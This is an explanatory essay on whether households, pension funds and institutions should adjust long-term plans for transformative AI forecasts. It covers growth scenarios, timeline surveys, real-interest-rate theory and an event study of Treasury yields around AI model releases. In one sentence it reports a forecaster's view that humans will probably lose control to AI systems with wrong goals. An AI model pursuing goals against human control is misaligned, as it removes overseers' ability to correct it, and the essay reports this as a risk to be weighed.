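# Should People and Institutions Change Long-Term Plans Because of Transformative AI Forecasts?

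## What would it mean to build AI forecasts into a long-term plan?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic growth, the value of human labour or the chance of human survival on a scale at least comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters expect it before 2030, and others around the middle of the century or later. Households take out thirty-year mortgages, pension funds promise incomes to workers who will retire in the 2060s, and universities put up buildings that should still be in use in the 2080s. These commitments rest on assumptions about future wages, investment returns, lifespans or demand, any of which transformative AI could overturn. When does such a forecast justify changing a plan, and what change does it justify?

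Pricing in an event means adjusting a price, contribution, budget or design today for the probability that the event will happen. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance. Suppose a house would cost $300,000 to rebuild, and one such house in a thousand burns down each year. The expected loss is $300 a year, and the owner pays an insurer that amount plus a margin. The owner doesn't expect a fire and has no reason to move out because of the risk, but still sets aside a small part of the household budget for it.

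An insurer gets the one-in-a-thousand figure from a long record of fires. Transformative AI has no such record, so a planner has to start from a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when it arrives. A timeline might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045, and some chance that it never comes. Forecasters publish their timelines, but we can only try to infer those of investors, for instance from bond prices. Older data are of limited help because transformative AI would be a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates growth, wages, mortality or demand, which makes past data misleading. A recession is not a structural break if the economy later returns to its old path. After a structural break in mortality, a pension actuary's century of mortality tables would accurately describe the old process but not the new one.

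### Five scenarios

A long-term plan would need more than a date for transformative AI, because AI could change the economy in several incompatible ways. The five scenarios below cover most of what forecasters discuss. The entries for lifespans and public transfers (state pensions, benefits, publicly funded health care) are conjecture based on what happens to growth and wages.

| Scenario | Growth | Wages | Returns on capital | Lifespans | Public transfers |
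|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | Near trend, or about half a point higher | Rise slowly | Near today's | Rise slowly | Ageing still strains budgets |
| Broad boom | One or two points above trend | Rise with output | Higher | Longer, if medical research speeds up | Easier to afford |
| Boom that displaces labour | Far above trend | Fall, perhaps steeply | High | Longer, at least for people who can pay | Most people need them; funding depends on taxing capital |
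| Catastrophe | Collapses | Collapse | Worthless or unenforceable claims | Cut short | Stop |
| Investment bust | Recession, then near trend | Stagnate while jobs disappear | Heavy losses on AI assets | Little change | More claims, less tax revenue |

The best-known estimate of modest change is the economist Daron Acemoglu's. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025, lays out the arithmetic. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect about 20% of US work tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average labour cost saving of 27% on each, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. The first two inputs come from studies published in 2023 and 2024. AI can do much more now, so this estimate works better as a low case than as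 a central one.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) presents three scenarios, ranging from modest change to a broad boom. In its June 2026 baseline, global productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grows 0.8% a year through the 2030s. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in the first scenario, roughly the midpoint of published estimates, and 1 point in the second. The third assumes a worldwide repeat of the strongest ten years of productivity growth on record, or 2.7% a year. The Bank calls this scenario transformative, though by a weaker standard than the definition above. It assumes that productivity gains raise output growth one for one, so the extra 1.9 points would lift this decade's potential growth of 2.2% to roughly 4%, which is a broad boom but not far above the 3.6% of the 2000s. The Bank treats its scenarios as upper bounds because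 they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones.

A boom that displaces labour looks quite different. In a simulation by the economists Korinek and Suh, also in Cunningham's collection, machines become able to do every task within 20 years. Growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. The model has no mass unemployment. Wages fall because workers compete with machines that are no longer scarce relative to people, since firms can keep building more. Income then goes to whoever owns the machines. Governments raise much of their revenue from earnings, so they would have to find a new tax base just as most voters came to depend on transfers.

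Mainstream economists currently worry most about the investment bust scenario. In a survey dated 30 November 2026, macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next US recession, though the most common answer put that recession in 2029 or later (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). The largest data-centre companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026, and it is unclear whether lenders and shareholders will keep funding them. In the *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), which the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) ran in September, business economists remained optimistic about AI and productivity but grew more wary of how companies finance the build-out. A bust would not show that transformative AI is impossible, since most of the internet's economic effects came after the dot-com crash.

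A 30-year-old worker deciding how much to save has reason to save less if AI brings a broad boom, because future income will be higher anyway. If the boom displaces labour, the worker has reason to save more and to own shares, since wages may not last. The risk of catastrophe is a reason to spend sooner. A bust would hurt workers who bought AI shares as protection against displacement. Longer lives would raise what a pension fund owes, and a bust would shrink the assets it pays from. Averaging the five scenarios doesn't help much, because a plan for the average of rising wages and an 85% fall would suit a world that nobody predicts.

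### Where timelines stand in late 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) questioned Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI speeds up AI research until it surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

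The main question is whether better AI can keep improving AI with a fixed stock of computer chips and roughly fixed data. If it can, this feedback loop might continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement and deliver a decade of progress in months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, would soon disappear. He also expects that humans will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially. His forecast therefore includes a high chance of catastrophe as well as an early date, and a planner who uses only the date misreads it.

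The two positions are closer for planning purposes than they sound. People insure houses against risks of one in a thousand, and even Erdil, the sceptic, puts the odds at one in ten or one in five.

Timeline forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect AI that could replace such a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The biggest single reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used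 to, mostly thanks to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. That surprise is a reason both to take short timelines seriously and not to rely too heavily on this particular model.

Larger panels give later dates. They usually forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task, but each defines it differently. In February 2026, the average forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median was 50 years away in 2020, though both dates moved two years later over the year to February 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and proven forecasters, had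 a median of 2050 in spring 2026, as Jason Lee reports in the Korean-language *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Its demanding definition requires AI to beat experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

Planners have reason to give more weight to the forecasters who expect faster progress, because they have recently been more accurate. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December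 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Todd also scored forecasts of AI's economic effects, which matter more for savers and pension funds. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

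### From capability to economic effect

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are different from forecasts of how it will affect output, wages, returns and employment, and the two can be decades apart. In the large survey of AI researchers that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites, the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, is 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour is 2116. It would be strange for firms to wait 69 years to use machines that do everything better, and some of the gap probably comes from how people react to the two questions. But the respondents clearly did not think that full automation would quickly follow high-level machine intelligence.

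*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates the likelihood of AI progress from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what they expected for the US economy in each case. Economists gave a 14% probability to the rapid case, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% if progress is rapid, while AI experts forecast 5.3% in the rapid case. Economists also expected rapid progress to cut the share of adults in the labour force from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and to leave the richest tenth with 80% of wealth. Their rapid case therefore falls somewhere between a broad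 boom and a mild version of the boom that displaces labour.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about the pace of AI progress. In a rough calculation that treats the economists' medians as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% lifts expected growth from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Leaving the chance at 14%, but replacing their 3.5% forecast for growth under rapid progress with Korinek and Suh's 18%, lifts expected growth to about 4.5%. So a planner could follow every update on AI timelines and still miss the estimate that affects expected growth more, which is how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid.

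The survey closed before the advances of mid-2026, which make 14% look low. They bear less on the 3.5%, which already assumes rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises economists' reasons for expecting such a small effect. These include the decades of delay seen with electricity and computers, sectors where human labour remains the bottleneck, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations. Some economists added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The delays and shortages are real, and the flat GDP and employment figures of the past 18 months fit them, but the figures could also be flat because AI is not yet capable enough to transform the economy. The arguments from human bottlenecks and precedent are weaker, since AI that can do nearly all human work would remove the bottleneck, and precedent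 would no longer hold if AI caused a structural break.

A planner needs the economic forecast because long-term plans don't use AI capability as an input. A mortgage depends on the borrower's wages, a pension fund on returns and lifespans, and a power plant on demand for electricity.

### How long commitments last

The lengths below are round, typical figures for commitments that start in 2027. The last three columns show how many years of each commitment remain at the Metaculus median, at Erdil's median for full automation and at the expert panel's median.

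| Commitment | Length in years | Ends | Years left in 2033 | Years left in 2040 | Years left in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 2031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgage | 30 | 2057 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Gas power plant | 40 | 2067 | 34 | 27 | 17 |
| Working life (age 22 to 67) | 45 | 2072 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| University building | 60 | 2087 | 54 | 47 | 37 |
| Pension promise (made at 25, last payment at 90) | 65 | 2092 | 59 | 52 | 42 |

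The degree looks safe only because the table counts just the years of study, while its benefits come during the working life that follows. On the timeline of Lifland and colleagues, AI might be able to automate all white-collar work before a student who enrols in 2027 reaches the second year. Every other commitment outlasts even the 2050 median. But all six end before 2116, the researchers' date for full automation of labour, as would a nuclear plant that ran for 80 years.

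## Why should transformative AI move interest rates?

Long-term interest rates affect the cost of a mortgage, the cost of funding a pension and whether a power plant is worth building. If investors already expect transformative AI, those rates may reflect some of its expected effects before a planner changes anything. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, are a fairly direct measure of it. In the US, these bonds are called TIPS.

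In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that short timelines should make real interest rates high, whether AI goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than now, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. Somebody still has to hold every bond, so interest rates rise until people are willing to hold them.

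At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the US was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong. They preferred interest rates to share prices as a gauge because extinction risk pushes share prices down, while faster growth could push them either way. Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to calculate what those profits are worth today.

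In November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define the good case as growth above 30% a year and the bad case as human extinction, which are extreme versions of the broad boom and the catastrophe. The core argument remains in later versions, including the current one from June 2026 and one from December 2024, whose abstract appears in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). But the argument leaves out the boom that displaces labour, which could push rates the other way.

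### Deriving the formula

The argument has a standard mathematical form, which uses six symbols:

- r is the real interest rate on a safe bond.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
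- g is average growth in consumption per person.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.
- δ (delta) is the extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity dies out, given that it has not done so yet.

Consider a household deciding whether to put one more dollar into a one-year bond. If it consumes c₀ today, the dollar is worth c₀^(−γ) to it now. The bond turns the dollar into e^r dollars next year, each worth c₁^(−γ), where c₁ is next year's consumption. The household doesn't know c₁, so it uses the expected value, E[c₁^(−γ)], and discounts that for impatience. The interest rate settles where buying the bond is neither better nor worse than spending the dollar:

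c₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ) × E[c₁^(−γ)]

Let x be the growth rate of consumption in logarithms, so that c₁/c₀ = e^x. Dividing both sides by c₀^(−γ) and rearranging gives

e^(−r) = e^(−ρ) × E[e^(−γx)]

If x follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ, the expected value on the right equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the formula:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

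Extinction is another reason the bond might be useless next year. The household survives to spend the money with probability e^(−δ). Multiplying the right-hand side by this probability gives the full equation, r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

The starting point below is 1% impatience, γ = 1, 2% growth and no uncertainty or extinction risk. Each row then changes one thing.

| Change | Calculation | Real rate |
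|---|---|---|
| None | 1% + 2% | 3% |
| Growth doubles to 4% | 1% + 4% | 5% |
| Growth rises to 30% | 1% + 30% | 31% |
| Standard deviation of growth rises to 20% | 3% − ½ × 0.20² | 1% |
| Extinction hazard of 1% a year | 3% + 1% | 4% |

The 31% figure is an example from Chow and colleagues, whose data contain no real rate above 5%. Raising γ from 1 to 2 would double the effect of growth but quadruple the effect of uncertainty, so the formula alone does not determine whether AI should raise rates.

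The g in this formula is the average of logarithmic growth. If g is instead the growth of expected consumption, the last term becomes ½γ(1 + γ)σ², which doubles the effect of uncertainty when γ is 1. Chow and colleagues use σ to mean 1/γ. They define δ as the probability of death, but their equation only works if δ is the probability of survival.

### What if nobody knows when AI will arrive?

The table treats faster growth as certain, but investors don't. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and there is a probability p that the payment will be worthless to its holder, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is so rich that the money makes no difference. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that these opposite extremes have the same effect on the bond's price. If nothing changes in the other outcomes, the price falls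 to (1 − p) times what it was. A rise of Δ in the annual yield multiplies the price of a 30-year bond by e^(−30Δ), so Δ = −ln(1 − p)/30.

This is a ceiling on the rise in yield, and the actual rise is smaller because a nearly worthless payment still has some value. The ceiling is higher for shorter bonds, which spread the same loss over fewer years.

| Chance that the payment is worthless | Most the 10-year yield can rise | Most the 30-year yield can rise |
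|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

An investor could therefore assign a 20% chance to extinction or utopia within 30 years and require less than one extra percentage point of yield. The US 30-year real rate rose by more than twice that much within 2022, from below zero in March to 1.6% in December, and central banks' fight against inflation can explain that rise without AI.

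A milder boom is even harder to detect. With γ = 1, a 50% chance that growth runs at 4% instead of 2% for the whole 30 years raises the yield by only 0.8 percentage points. People in the faster case end up about 1.8 times as rich as in the slower one, so the payment is worth 56% as much to them.

Ten-year yields look more informative, since a 50% chance of a worthless payment would raise them sharply, but explosive growth would take years to make a payment nearly worthless. At 30% growth and γ = 1, an extra dollar takes nearly nine years to lose 90% of its value. If explosive growth began in 2033, the Metaculus median for AGI, a dollar in 2036 would still have 46% of its initial value. Extinction would make money worthless faster. So ordinary ten-year yields are good evidence against a widespread belief that extinction or explosive growth is imminent, but poor evidence against the later or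 milder timelines that most forecasters hold.

Some writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from yields. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year bond pays out before most of that period, so its yield is weak evidence about it. The 30-year rate the paper also cites, 1.6%, is more relevant. But raising the chance that a bond's payment will be worthless from 1% to 10% adds at most about 0.3 percentage points to a 30-year yield, and the paper's conclusion depends on distinguishing between such probabilities.

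Detecting a rise of that size would also require knowing what the yield would be without AI. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) reports that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest (roughly, the real rate that keeps the economy in balance) by about five percentage points in advanced economies over half a century. Ageing, government debt and similar factors could easily hide a one-point AI effect or be mistaken for it.

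Halperin seems to accept most of this. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, he called the argument a "simple gut check". The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in at least two decades but within historical norms. Halperin thinks this rules out the possibility that markets confidently expect 30% growth in the near future, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Even 5% growth would be a very large change for a pension fund or a university.

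### Growth and real rates in the data

The theory predicts higher real rates in countries and periods with higher expected growth. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues tested this with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations. They measured real rates in two ways. One used inflation-linked bonds, which only some countries issue. The other subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, which let them use data from 89 countries. They removed an estimate of default risk from both measures.

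One extra percentage point of expected GDP growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 points higher in the inflation-linked sample and 0.19 points higher in the larger one. Comparing changes in growth expectations with changes in rates gave coefficients that ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. That coefficient corresponds to γ in the formula. Taken literally, 0.53 would mean that a jump from 2% to 30% growth raises real rates by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be impossible to overlook.

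The relationship is loose, though. Expected growth accounted for between 1% and 27% of the variation in real rates, depending on the regression. Chow and colleagues also planned to test cause and effect using patent announcements, but that part of the paper was still unfinished in November 2023. The forecasts in the data were for ordinary growth, so any estimate for 30% growth extrapolates far outside the sample.

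Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version again finds a positive link, this time between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth. They contrast this with earlier studies that found a modest or negative link (Hansen and Seshadri 2013; Hamilton et al. 2016; Borio et al. 2017; Lunsford and West 2019; Rogoff et al. 2024). Those studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

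Both choices matter. When a central bank raises rates, it slows the economy over the next year or two, so high rates go with low growth in the short run even if the long-run link is positive. Many researchers estimate expected inflation from past inflation alone. In September 2023 that method would have given 3.7% for the US, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been a full point too low. Chow and colleagues are probably right that their measures are better. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so overlapping ten-year periods provide very few independent observations.

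There is no comparable evidence for extinction risk because no one has a record of how that risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on nuclear war conflicts. The forum post reports that Americans who feared it more saved less, while the November paper describes most of the same literature as finding the opposite. Nuclear war is also an imperfect comparison to extinction, because survivors would need their savings.

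### Competing for wealth before AI arrives

Chow and colleagues assume that growth benefits everyone. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what happens if AI takes over all human work and the income goes to people who were already rich. In this model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when transformative AI arrives, and AI workers replace human workers one for one. Each household receives a share of the AI workers and their wages. A parameter λ (lambda) sets how much that share depends on the household's wealth on the day transformative AI arrives. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, so households have nothing to compete for. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour.

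Before AI arrives, owning capital therefore provides both the ordinary return and a claim on future AI labour. Maresca calls the second benefit the strategic premium. It grows with the chance that AI arrives soon, with λ, and with the wages that AI workers will earn. Bonds carry no such claim in the model, so a household that lends its money gives up that claim and demands a higher interest rate to compensate.

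Maresca took one timeline from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and another from Metaculus. The table shows real interest rates in the first year.

| Timeline and value of λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, no competition (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra, proportional shares (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra, strong competition (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus, no competition (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
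| Metaculus, proportional shares (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus, strong competition (λ = 4) | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Competition raises one-year rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16% when shares are proportional, and stronger competition raises them only slightly more. Unusually, interest rates and saving are both high. Households in the model are identical, so when all of them save more, none gains on the others and all have consumed less. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

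The model's numbers are not a forecast. Its households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The result also depends on treating bonds and capital differently. If bonds counted equally towards a household's share of AI labour, lenders would give up none of that share, and the extra saving would lower the returns on both. The mechanism still gives a saver who fears displacement a reason to own capital instead of lending.

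AI investment can raise interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, and Tyler Cowen predicted in a 2024 column that this demand would push real rates up for a considerable time. Korinek sets the natural rate in an economy run mostly by machines equal to the machine economy's growth rate minus depreciation. The effect is small for now because lower housing investment offsets the surge in data centres, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). Investment demand also makes it harder to infer AI timelines from interest rates. A company may borrow to build data centres because it expects good profits from ordinary software, and this borrowing would raise rates even if no lender believed in transformative AI.

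### Reasons why rates might not rise

Growth lowers the value of an extra dollar only if people run out of things they badly want. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI mainly produces more of what people already have, they will care less about an extra dollar. If it produces new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they may want money in 2050 more than they do now. Chow and colleagues accept this, citing the economist Philip Trammell, and also accept that rates might not respond to growth if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise rates. Past growth also brought many new goods, and Chow and colleagues still find a positive link between growth and real rates. It is less clear that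 the link would hold if growth were much faster and came mostly from new goods.

A second objection is that hardly anyone borrows more because they expect the world to end. Anyone who did would face ruin if it didn't end, so a sensible person plans for the outcomes in which plans still matter. This is a good argument against reckless borrowing, but the theory doesn't require it. Rates also rise if people save slightly less, or if professional investors demand a slightly higher return to hold long bonds. Chow and colleagues add that the theory can hold even if households are entirely short-sighted, as long as financial markets are forward-looking. Still, a fund manager who has never thought about extinction will not demand a higher return because of it, and we can infer little about fund managers from the evidence from Malawi.

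Precautionary saving is the most serious problem because it can reverse the result. Uncertainty about AI is mostly about which path the economy will follow for decades, so the effects of faster or slower growth accumulate. When γ is 1, a standard deviation of 2% in average growth over 30 years lowers the 30-year yield by 0.6 points, compared with 0.02 points if growth varies independently from year to year with the same standard deviation. When γ is 2, the uncertainty about average growth lowers the yield by 2.4 points, about as much as a 50% chance of a worthless payment could raise it.

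Displacement has an even stronger effect on people who live on wages. Suppose these people set bond prices and see a 10% chance that AI will cut their consumption to 15% of what it would otherwise be, in line with Korinek and Suh's 85% fall in wages. With γ = 1, a dollar would be worth 6.7 times as much to them in that case. The bond insures them against this loss, so they accept a 30-year yield that is 1.5 points lower. If they also see a separate 20% chance that AI will make the payment worthless, they give transformative AI a 30% chance in total, and the yield is still 1.0 point lower than it would be without AI.

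Maresca has since built a model along these lines. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds may see their consumption fall. In Maresca's earlier model, rates soar. The main difference is whether the people who hold bonds also share in the gains from AI. In a third model, described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, people save heavily as a precaution and rates rise moderately.

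In their forum post, Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would dominate, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. The first reply is weaker for safe bonds, which the newly rich may not want to hold. The second conflicts with Korinek and Suh's simulation, in which wages collapse while the economy grows very fast. Andrews and Farboodi also note that yields could fall without anyone becoming poorer, if the winners from AI save most of their gains or if faster growth makes government debt safer. They take these possibilities seriously because Treasury yields have tended to fall around major AI releases.

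### Could traders profit from being right?

If markets underestimate AI, investors should be able to profit by trading against the mistake. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mistake would leave $1 trillion in unclaimed profit in the US Treasury market alone. The obvious trade is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back after yields rise and prices fall.

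The trade is difficult because it has to pay out before transformative AI arrives. Profits are useless after extinction and nearly useless in a world of abundance, so the trader needs other investors to change their minds while money still matters. A shorter timeline gives those investors less time to do so.

The trade is also risky in the meantime. Suppose a trader sells short $100 million of 30-year inflation-linked bonds that make a single payment. If the whole market comes to believe there is a 20% chance that the payment will be worthless, the bonds lose at most 20% of their value, so the trader makes at most $20 million. If yields instead fall by one point first, for example because of a recession, the bonds gain 35% and the trader is down $35 million. The broker will demand more collateral, and a trader who cannot provide it has to close the position at a loss, even if the forecast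 about AI was correct.

Borrowing offers a way around the first problem. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow while real rates are low and spend the money now. This doesn't require anyone else to come to agree with them, since they benefit when they spend the money. But few people can borrow for 30 years at anything close to the government's rate, and lenders usually want collateral. People who expect AI soon would have to control a great deal of money, and be willing to risk it, before their opinions affected the yield on US government debt.

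## What have bond markets done so far?

Interest rates reflect too many things for their level to reveal much about AI timelines, but changes in rates when AI news arrives might be more informative. A US Treasury bond makes the same payments whether or not any AI company succeeds, so if its price moves when a new model comes out, investors may think that AI will affect the whole economy. In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields fall around model releases, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest.

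### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most consistently rank near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of chatbot answers. They listed the companies' main releases from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025. That gave 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

They then tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. They started early because some outsiders see models before the public does. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. On average, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release and were still lower six weeks after it. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of 0.1 points adds about 3% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment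 in 30 years.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bonds in those years. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. So Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the fall could be a coincidence.

The permutation test compares how yields changed around the real release dates with how they changed around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real list. If few random sets produce a change as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that companies were equally likely to release a model on any trading day of a given year. That may be wrong, since one company's release might prompt another's.

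The time-shift test doesn't need this assumption. It keeps the real release dates, including any clusters, and slides the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lines up with the wrong days. It does assume that yields behaved in broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025.

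A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. "Good news" here only means faster progress. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

The table shows p-values, which measure how likely a change at least as extreme as the one observed would be if releases had no effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted them to account for testing many maturities at once.

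| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. Over the shorter window, the ten-year inflation-linked yield also fell more when the Metaculus date moved forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

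The results also hold up reasonably well under other checks. Leaving out any single release makes little difference, although leaving out certain groups of two or three makes the results statistically insignificant. The fall around good news remains significant at long maturities when the fake dates come only from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences. It also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

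The finding is less convincing for two reasons. First, the release windows overlap. With thirty windows of 61 trading days in 38 months, the average trading day falls inside more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that assumes the effects of neighbouring releases simply add up, which they admit is imperfect. Second, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, whose chips several of the companies use, showed a clear share price pattern around releases of either kind. Nvidia's share price is volatile enough to hide a modest effect, and good AI news could move shares in either direction. Still, it is odd that news important enough to move 20-year Treasuries had no clear effect on Nvidia's shares.

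### What lower yields could mean

Andrews and Farboodi use a model much like the formula in the previous section to infer investors' beliefs from the fall in yields. Their extinction hazard also includes the chance of a utopia in which money no longer matters. They look at the rates investors charge today for lending that starts ten years from now, assuming that AI's long-run effects will have begun by then. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around a release.

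If γ is 2, a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth would explain the fall in rates, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098. So would a fall of 0.098 points in the annual chance of extinction or utopia, or a mixture of the two. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but its effects accumulate, so rates at the longest horizons would fall the most. Rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from 11 to 20 years, so in the model, uncertainty explains almost none of the fall.

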